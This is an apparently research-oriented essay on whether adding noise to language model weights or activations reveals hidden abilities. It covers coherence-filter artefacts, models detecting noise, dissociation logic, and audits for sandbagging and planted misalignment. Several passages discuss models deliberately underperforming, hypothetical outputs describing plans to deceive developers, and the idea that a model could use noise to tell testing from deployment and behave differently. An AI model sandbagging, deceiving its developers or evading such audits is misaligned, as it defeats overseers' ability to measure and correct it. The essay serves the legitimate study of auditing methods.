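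Researchers often ask a judge to score coherence separately and discard any answer below a threshold. Betley and colleagues did this in their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. What the threshold removes depends on how the judge interprets coherence. A Python palindrome checker can be coherent code and still be an incoherent answer to an unrelated question. If the judge doesn't see the prompt, or attends mainly to grammar, text that has drifted from the question will pass.

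A noisy model's confidence can't replace a judge, because neither high nor low confidence reliably identifies broken text. At α = 4 and above, the Ouro models gave their chosen tokens an average probability of 88 to 94 per cent, compared with 79 to 82 per cent without noise. A model that has printed the same symbol 50 times can assign a probability of almost 100 per cent to the next token. LoopUS, however, became less confident at high noise levels.

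### What a coherence filter keeps

Even an accurate judge can let through many artefacts when most of the outputs are incoherent. Suppose a noisy model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are coherent, and 20 of those contain something striking, such as an admission of hostile aims. The judge passes all 100 coherent outputs, but it also wrongly passes 5 per cent of the 900 incoherent ones, or 45. If it labels 18 of those 45 as striking, the experimenter has 38 hits, of which 18, or 47 per cent, are artefacts.

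In this example, the judge finds 40 per cent of the broken text it passes striking, compared with 20 per cent of the coherent text. That seems plausible, because disconnected fragments leave a reader free to imagine what connects them. If these rates stay the same, the reliability of the hits depends heavily on how much of the output is coherent:

| Coherent outputs per 1,000 | Coherent hits | Incoherent hits | Artefacts among all hits |
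|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 180 | 2 | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 47% |
| 20 | 4 | about 20 | 83% |

The judge is therefore reliable at low noise but nearly useless close to the point of collapse, where researchers often look for unusual behaviour. This is easy to fix, since a person can read 38 outputs in a few minutes and throw out the broken ones.

The 20 coherent hits are harder to interpret. Filtering out obviously damaged text leaves a biased sample of the model's behaviour, partly because short answers are more likely to survive. In the earlier example, where any token could introduce a fatal error, about 90 per cent of short answers survived but only 22 per cent of long ones. Suppose a model gives short refusals half the time and long, helpful answers the other half, and noise does not change this preference. Short refusals would make up 0.90/(0.90 + 0.22), or about 80 per cent, of the answers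 that pass the filter. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that noise had revealed a more cautious model.

A filter is also more likely to keep text in which noise changed one important token and then did no further harm. For example, a model asked whether it plans to deceive its developers might normally begin with "No", while a noised copy begins with "Yes". The copy may then describe a plan in fluent detail, because answers that begin with "Yes" tend to continue that way. The detail makes the answer more alarming, but it is not independent evidence, since it all follows from the first word. A simple check is to make the unperturbed model begin with "Yes". If it writes much the same plan, the noise may have contributed only that first word.

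Misread prompts pose a similar problem. The noisy Ouro models often misread harmful requests as harmless ones, and the opposite could presumably happen too. If a model misread an innocent question about an audit as one about causing an accident, its answer would look like unprompted dangerous advice.

Filtering out incoherent output also favours copies that the noise has barely changed. Their text should be closer to what the original model would write, so it deserves to be taken more seriously than text from a badly damaged copy. This argument for filtering is strongest when the noise is mild and nearly all of the output is coherent, because the filter then discards too little to distort the results much. When only one output in ten survives, the surviving text may reflect the filter as much as the model. Filtering removes the most obvious artefacts, but fluent artefacts then make up a larger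 share of the remaining text.

### Models that notice the noise

The text a perturbed model produces might also be a response to the noise itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one of them and asked which sentence had been perturbed. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. With enough noise, all of them reached about 80 per cent accuracy or better, and most got every question right.

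To check whether noise biased the models towards choosing the affected sentence whatever the question, the team perturbed one of two sentences and asked something unrelated, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of noise levels, the models still answered at least 95 per cent of these questions correctly, so they could detect the noise and still interpret simple text correctly. For most models, the team also ruled out the possibility that the model was just picking the less probable sentence.

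The models did somewhat less well when they had to judge whether a single sentence had been perturbed. Without noise, none answered yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the top of the usable noise range, most answered yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time, though a few, including Llama-3.1-8B, were much less reliable. In a control, the models had to say whether a perturbed English sentence was in French. None answered yes more than 17.1 per cent of the time, so the noise wasn't just making them agree with everything.

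This finding shows that a model under mild noise can correctly report that something has happened to its activations, so some of what a noisy model says about itself can be true. But it also makes less direct remarks harder to interpret. If a noisy model writes that something feels wrong, it may be reacting to the perturbation, and the remark would then be no evidence of what the model is like when unperturbed.

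The finding could also matter for sandbagging tests. A model that recognises the noise might take it as a sign of testing and try harder to hide its ability, or it might equally decide to answer properly. Fornasiere and colleagues raise the related concern that a model could use traces of noise to tell training from deployment and behave differently in each, but they didn't test whether any model does this.

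It is uncertain whether models can detect weight noise in the same way. In these experiments, the noise affected only one sentence, so the models could compare it with the rest of the prompt. The question mentioned that a perturbation was possible, and the models only had to choose an answer. Weight noise affects every token, including the computation needed to detect it. The ability to detect noise in a single sentence seems to begin before assistant fine-tuning, since a base model from the Olmo family could already locate the perturbed sentence more often than chance.

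### What to report

Filtering can change how a model appears to behave, so researchers should publish all the outputs, including discarded ones, along with the prompts and the grader's decisions. Other people can then apply a different threshold or read the hits themselves. It would also help to label a random sample of outputs by hand and report how often the grader passes broken text, because the calculation above depends heavily on that rate.

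A paper should report what share of outputs are coherent beside every result, for each noise level σ. Suppose that 20 outputs in 1,000 are both coherent and striking at each of two noise levels, but that 900 are coherent at the lower level and only 100 at the higher. Striking text then rises from 2.2 to 20 per cent of coherent outputs but stays at 2 per cent of all outputs. If a paper gave only the first pair of figures, the behaviour would seem to have increased ninefold, when only the amount of incoherent text had changed.

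These figures need a baseline at σ = 0. One of the looped models, Parcae, gave broken answers to 52 per cent of the safety prompts without noise, and to about 55 per cent at α = 4. It was a base model not trained to follow instructions, and such models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding. Anyone who saw only the second figure would wrongly attribute the broken answers mostly to the noise.

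Researchers should report likelihood and generation scores together wherever the task allows both, along with the number of unreadable answers and the score expected from guessing. If the likelihood score stays well above chance while the generation score collapses, the model has probably kept some of the relevant knowledge but can't write a usable answer. If the generation score rises while the likelihood score stays the same, the perturbation may have improved only the format of the answers. If both rise from a starting point above chance, the perturbation is much more likely to have changed which answer the model favours.

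## What damage can show about function, and the tests that would decide

Careful grading can establish what a perturbed model still does, but not what its failures show about the unperturbed model. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they use brain injuries to study how a healthy mind works. They have argued for decades about which patterns of loss support which conclusions, and part of the argument was about small artificial networks with noise in their weights.

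### Single and double dissociation

Chater and Ganis (1991) describe a single dissociation as a pattern in which a patient does very badly on one task but normally, or nearly so, on another. The failed task may just be easier to disrupt, so this pattern doesn't show that the injury destroyed something used only for that task. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the usual solution to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 Teuber pointed out that if touch survived the same damage, sight might simply be more vulnerable. Better evidence would come from a double dissociation, in which another patient, injured elsewhere, could tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

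Bullinaria gives a well-known example from reading in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). One patient, KT, could read every regular and invented word on a test, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that people have one system for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words.

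Davies lists three assumptions behind the inference: that the mind consists of somewhat independent components (modularity), that damage can impair or remove components but not add new ones (subtractivity), and that all healthy people have the same components (universality). Even if all three hold, he argues, a double dissociation supports the two-component explanation only to the extent that this explanation is better than the alternatives, and doesn't prove that two components exist.

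Universality is easy to satisfy with language models, because an experimenter can damage thousands of copies of the same network. Subtractivity is much more doubtful, because noise changes weights instead of removing them. On the reachability reading, the result is a slightly different model that does something the original did not.

Teuber's remedy is also difficult to apply to sandbagging. If noise stops the wrong answers and leaves the ability intact, that is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require noise that destroys the ability and leaves the suppression working. But a model that computes the right answer in order to avoid it can't reliably avoid that answer once it can no longer compute it. A double dissociation is possible only if the suppression works without the ability, as it does in a model that just favours option E.

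### Dissociations without separate modules

In a 1988 book examining the method, Tim Shallice listed several kinds of system that could produce dissociations without having modules. But he thought nobody had yet shown a strong double dissociation within a properly distributed network. David Plaut reported one in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), using a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some damaged versions read concrete words much better than abstract ones, and others did the opposite, although the network had no separate component for either.

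*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this happened. Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words. Concrete words therefore relied more on the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back to the units for meaning, and less on the forward connections from spelling. Damage to the forward connections mainly harmed abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mainly harmed concrete words. Bullinaria, who had argued that double dissociations require modules, thinks the disagreement with Plaut is largely about terminology. One could call two sets of connections modules if they do partly different work, but these aren't modules for concrete and abstract words.

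Random damage to the same set of connections could produce either deficit, a result that is harder to explain away. In *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, Malharin and Magnuson (2023) repeated this result in a simpler network that mapped the sounds of words to their meanings. They trained 10 networks, made 10 copies of each and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from sound to meaning. Both deficits appeared at every level of damage. Removing connections among the meaning units, by contrast, impaired only concrete words, so the effect of that damage did reflect a division of labour.

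*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose that the coding and arithmetic scores of noisy copies of a language model vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Of 1,000 copies, four or five would score at least 7.5 points above average in coding and at least 7.5 below in arithmetic, and about as many would show the reverse. An experimenter who reported only one copy of each kind would seem to have found separate mechanisms for coding and arithmetic.

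Comparing different amounts of damage can also create a false double dissociation, which Bullinaria calls a resource artefact. Two tasks might depend on the same resource in different ways, so that mild damage harms one more and severe damage harms the other more. If a copy with σ = 0.002 fails at coding and another with σ = 0.005 fails at arithmetic, the reason may only be that the two tasks' performance curves cross as σ increases.

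Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari console, disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining transistors, about 385 of the chip's 3,510, were needed for some games but not others. A few seemed to be specific to a single game, such as Donkey Kong.

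No transistor in the processor is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and each game uses some of them and not others. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. The equivalent for a language model would be to test separately the abilities that a task requires. If a damaged copy fails at coding, for example, such tests would show whether it has lost the ability to follow a format or to keep track of a long answer.

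Chater rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering structure, but he notes that even a single dissociation can be a serious problem for a specific theory. For instance, the patient who could read real words but not invented ones was hard to reconcile with some network models of reading. Damage is therefore more useful for choosing between theories that predict different results than for discovering a structure nobody had proposed.

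### What errors can reveal

In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice learned much more from damaging a network by studying its mistakes. They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. People with it may make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", but nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe the experiment in detail in *Deep dyslexia*.

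Hinton and Shallice trained a network to turn the letters of 40 short words into their meanings. The words belonged to five categories, including animals and foods, and each meaning was represented with 68 features such as "soft" or "has legs". The researchers then removed units or connections, or added random noise to the weights. They counted the output as a word only if it was close to that word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's meaning.

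Answering "dog" for "cat" was an error of meaning, "cot" was a visual error, "rat" was both, and "mug" was unrelated. Damage almost anywhere in the network made the first three kinds of error more common, relative to unrelated errors, than they would have been if the network had chosen wrong words at random. Random choice would have made about half the errors unrelated. Damage near the letters tended to cause more visual errors, and damage near the meanings caused more errors of meaning.

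The network settles on an answer by starting from a rough guess and moving towards the nearest familiar meaning, known as an attractor. Words with similar spellings start close together, and the network has to separate them. Damage shifts the boundaries between attractors, so "cat" may end up at the meaning of "cot" or of a similar animal. The mixture of errors therefore reflected how the network had arranged its words, which the percentage of correct answers could not have revealed.

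Even outputs too poor to count as words contained information. After Hinton and Shallice cut one set of connections, the network gave the right word 40 per cent of the time and no recognisable word otherwise. In 91.7 per cent of these failures, the output was still closest to the right category, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Likelihood scoring can likewise detect knowledge in a language model that no longer writes usable answers.

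However, one of their patterns was an accident. When they cut another set of connections, the network still read 75 per cent of food words but no more than 34 per cent of the words in any other category, as if it had a module for food. The pattern disappeared when they trained a second version of the network from different random starting weights and damaged it in the same way.

Patterns of error can also come from the training data. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, rebuilt an earlier network in which noise in the weights had impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of manufactured objects. They reproduced this result but traced it to statistical properties of the training items. With a different training set, cutting connections impaired the naming of manufactured objects more. Bullinaria similarly finds that networks learn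 frequent and regular items more firmly, and that these items survive more damage. In a language model, arithmetic would then survive more damage than a habit learned in brief fine-tuning.

Stronger support for the reading network came from people without brain injuries. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that healthy readers make both visual errors and errors of meaning when trying to recognise degraded words, and that the undamaged network does the same when its input is degraded. The errors the network made when damaged therefore reflected something about normal reading.

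Experimenters who perturb language models should therefore record the answers as well as the score. For example, the model trained to raise the first digit of every sum answers 72 to 27 + 35. If copies with noise added to their weights stop answering 72 and nearly all answer 62, the right answer has survived somewhere in the model. If they give scattered answers such as 61, 3,562 and 9, the noise has probably damaged the arithmetic too.

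### A control for what the method can produce by itself

Researchers who use probes have faced a related problem. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from a network's activations, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to assign the labels itself.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 93 on random labels, and another scores 96 and 70. The second is better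 evidence about the network because it could have learned much less by itself. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the language model ELMo were not selective.

Noise experiments can use the same idea. An experimenter who scores 500 noisy copies of a model on 100 four-option questions could also score them against a randomly shuffled answer key. If the copies answer at random, the best one will match about 38 of the shuffled answers through selection alone. A best score of 40 on the real key would then mean very little, whereas a score of 70 would need an explanation other than selection.

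### Tests on which the readings disagree

The three readings predict different results for several experiments:

| Test | Suppression | Fragility | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Many directions restore the ability | Random directions change little or break the model | A few directions help, and others bring out different behaviours |
| Control models | The suspect model gains more than a similar model that hides nothing | Each model gets worse or drifts towards guessing | Both models gain about equally |
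| Independent noise vectors | Copies agree on a specific answer | Copies fail in various ways or repeat stock text | Copies do well at different things |
| Held-out items | Items not used in choosing or training the copy return too | Scores stay at or below the guessing level | Similar questions improve, but unrelated facts do not return |
| Increasing σ | The average score rises, then collapses | The average stays flat, then falls | The average falls while the best copies improve |
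| Unperturbed model | Other prompts or rare samples show the same ability | Its behaviour has no special relation to the noisy text | Brief further training produces the behaviour |

Comparing against random weight changes matters most when the experimenter found the interesting change by searching. If a chosen change makes the model describe a plan to deceive its developers, and none of 500 random changes of the same length does, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of random changes of that length would produce the behaviour. Changes of equal length can disturb two models by different amounts, so it also helps to match changes by how much they alter the models' output probabilities.

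Two control models are better than one because they test different explanations. A model that never had the ability shows how far guessing, selection and the test itself can raise a score. It can't separate suppression from reachability, because a model that never learned arithmetic probably has no nearby weights that do arithmetic well either. To separate those two, the experimenter needs an honest twin as the second control, and hard questions, as in the example of 27 + 35.

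Held-out questions are needed even without retraining, because choosing the best noisy copy is a form of fitting. The experimenter should choose the copy using half of the questions and report its score on the other half. To test knowledge, the questions should cover independent facts, as in the relearning test. Gains on new mathematics questions, such as RandOpt's, are compatible with both suppression and reachability.

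Measuring the score over the full range of σ guards against the resource artefacts that can appear when experimenters compare single noise levels. If a model starts below chance, its average score may rise on the fragility reading too, but only as far as chance. While the noise is small, experimenters can also test the effect of subtracting it instead of adding it, as Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did. If the noise disrupts a delicate mechanism, adding it and subtracting it should often both help, but if adding it moves the model towards a nearby model that scores better, subtracting it should usually lower the score.

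The most direct test of a claim about hidden ability is to look for that ability in the unperturbed model. An experimenter could write down which abilities the noisy copies' output suggests, then test for them at σ = 0 with new prompts or many samples. Failing to find an ability would not prove it absent, but finding it would make the noisy text much less important as evidence.

### Agreement among perturbed copies

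One of these tests already has a practical use. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, look for hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They perturb a model several times, ask each copy the same question and measure how much the answers vary. If a fraction p_j of the copies give answer j, the variation is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j.

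When all ten copies answer 62, H is 0. When seven give 62 and three give 72, H is about 0.61, and when all ten give different answers, it is about 2.30. The method treats a high value as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Liu and colleagues added noise to the activations of feed-forward units in the upper layers, which is roughly equivalent to changing some of the model's weights. They also let the model sample its words at random, since that alone produces some variation. To measure detection, they paired hallucinations with sound answers and counted how often the hallucination had the higher H. For Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, this rose from 71.6 per cent with sampling alone to 76.1 per cent when they added noise. Noise improved detection in all 15 combinations of five models and three question sets, but the gains ranged from almost nothing to 6.7 points.

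This is good evidence that agreement under perturbation carries information about the unperturbed model, though Liu and colleagues also show that much of the signal is available without noise. Agreement indicates that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be false. For example, perturbed copies of the model trained to raise the first digit might all give the same wrong answer, 72.

Agreement among perturbed copies could still help evaluators who have no answer key. If ten copies abandon the original model's answer to a difficult problem and eight of them give the same unusual number, they are unlikely to have reached it independently by chance. The experimenter should check that the copies don't give that number to other problems, since a general bias towards it would also produce agreement. Agreement on details also matters when the copies produce alarming text. Ten different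 stories about deceiving humans probably reflect a common kind of story in the training data, but that explanation would be less convincing if all ten copies described the same specific plan.

### Tests on models whose secrets are known

A method can pass all these checks and still fail to find hidden behaviour, so researchers also test it on models in which they have planted some. Poser, a benchmark of such models, reported that random noise in the activations was very good at distinguishing misaligned models from aligned ones, because the misaligned models' answers changed more. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the test and compared the results with those from noise in the weights.

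EleutherAI confirmed the result for activations when the noise was at least 14 times as long as a steering vector, a change to the activations that researchers use to alter a model's behaviour. Noise that strong might have made the models' text useless, but the comparison used only probabilities. With noise in the weights, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and the size of the change did not identify them well. Limiting the weight noise to the layer where activation noise had revealed the difference did not help.

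This is a serious problem for the view that hidden aims make a model generally sensitive to perturbation, since both kinds of noise should have revealed that sensitivity. A related measure did even worse at identifying unusual inputs, scoring 0.38, where 0.5 is chance. EleutherAI concluded that weights are inherently meaningless and turned to studying changes in training data instead. That conclusion seems too strong, since subtracting a task vector can have a specific effect, but the result does suggest that adding random noise to the weights is a poor way to find meaning in them.

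The benchmark is also easier than a real audit, because its method compares two models and labels the one that changes more as misaligned. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) reports a more realistic test. A red team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on at least one evaluation. A blue team had to identify those models without knowing how many there were or on which evaluations they underperformed.

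In the first phase, the blue team had up to 160 person-hours and could read outputs, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging the three that were not. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

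The researchers tried fuzzing only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They added noise to the weights and, like Tice and colleagues, divided the best score under noise by the original score. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both are normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen non-sandbagged one only about 66 per cent of the time. Models that the researchers had merely told to sandbag typically doubled their scores, so results from prompted models may overstate how well fuzzing works.

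*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that success after the game is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with the same method. People who know the answer can choose noise levels, tasks and thresholds that suit it, even unintentionally. The result here was weak despite that advantage.

Training restored the ability much better than noise did. Training on a single correct demonstration from an evaluation brought both sandbagging models to full performance on that evaluation. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, which made it less useful for identifying the ones that were. That limitation may not matter to a developer who only needs to know what a model can do, but it does matter to someone investigating whether the model is sandbagging.

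### How much a positive result should count

The rate of false alarms matters so much because hidden abilities may be uncommon. Suppose that 5 per cent of models hide an ability, and that a noise test gives a positive signal in 90 per cent of those. If f is the share of ordinary models that also give the signal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with the signal is hiding something:

P(hiding | signal) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × f).

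When f is 10 per cent, a model that gives the signal has a 32 per cent chance of hiding an ability. Out of 1,000 models, 45 of the 50 that hide an ability give the signal, but so do 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. When f is 50 per cent, 475 ordinary models give the signal and the probability falls to 9 per cent. The work on neural thickets suggests that noise improves many ordinary models on some tasks, so an f of 50 per cent may be realistic for any test that counts every improvement as a signal.

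The auditing results imply that a cut-off halfway between the two average ratios would flag about 60 per cent of sandbagged tasks and about 36 per cent of the others. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of sandbagging from the same 5 per cent to only about 8 per cent.

Evaluators also need to test many ordinary models before they can claim a low false-alarm rate. If none of 10 ordinary models gives the signal, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the example above, a rate that high would make the probability of hiding about 15 per cent.

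If a second, independent test had the same 90 and 10 per cent rates, a positive result on it would raise the probability from 32 to 81 per cent. But repeating the noise test with new random vectors would not usually count as an independent test. If an ordinary model improves because noise fixes its formatting, it will probably improve again with different noise. A test of held-out facts, or a new prompt given to the unperturbed model, is less likely to go wrong for the same reason.

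A negative result is less informative when the test is less sensitive. If noise exposes 90 per cent of hidden abilities and the false-positive rate, f, is 10 per cent, a negative result lowers the probability that the model is hiding an ability from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Roger's failure to unlock a mathematics model with activation noise suggests that the sensitivity could be much lower for long answers. If noise exposes only 30 per cent of such abilities, a negative result lowers the probability only to about 4 per cent.
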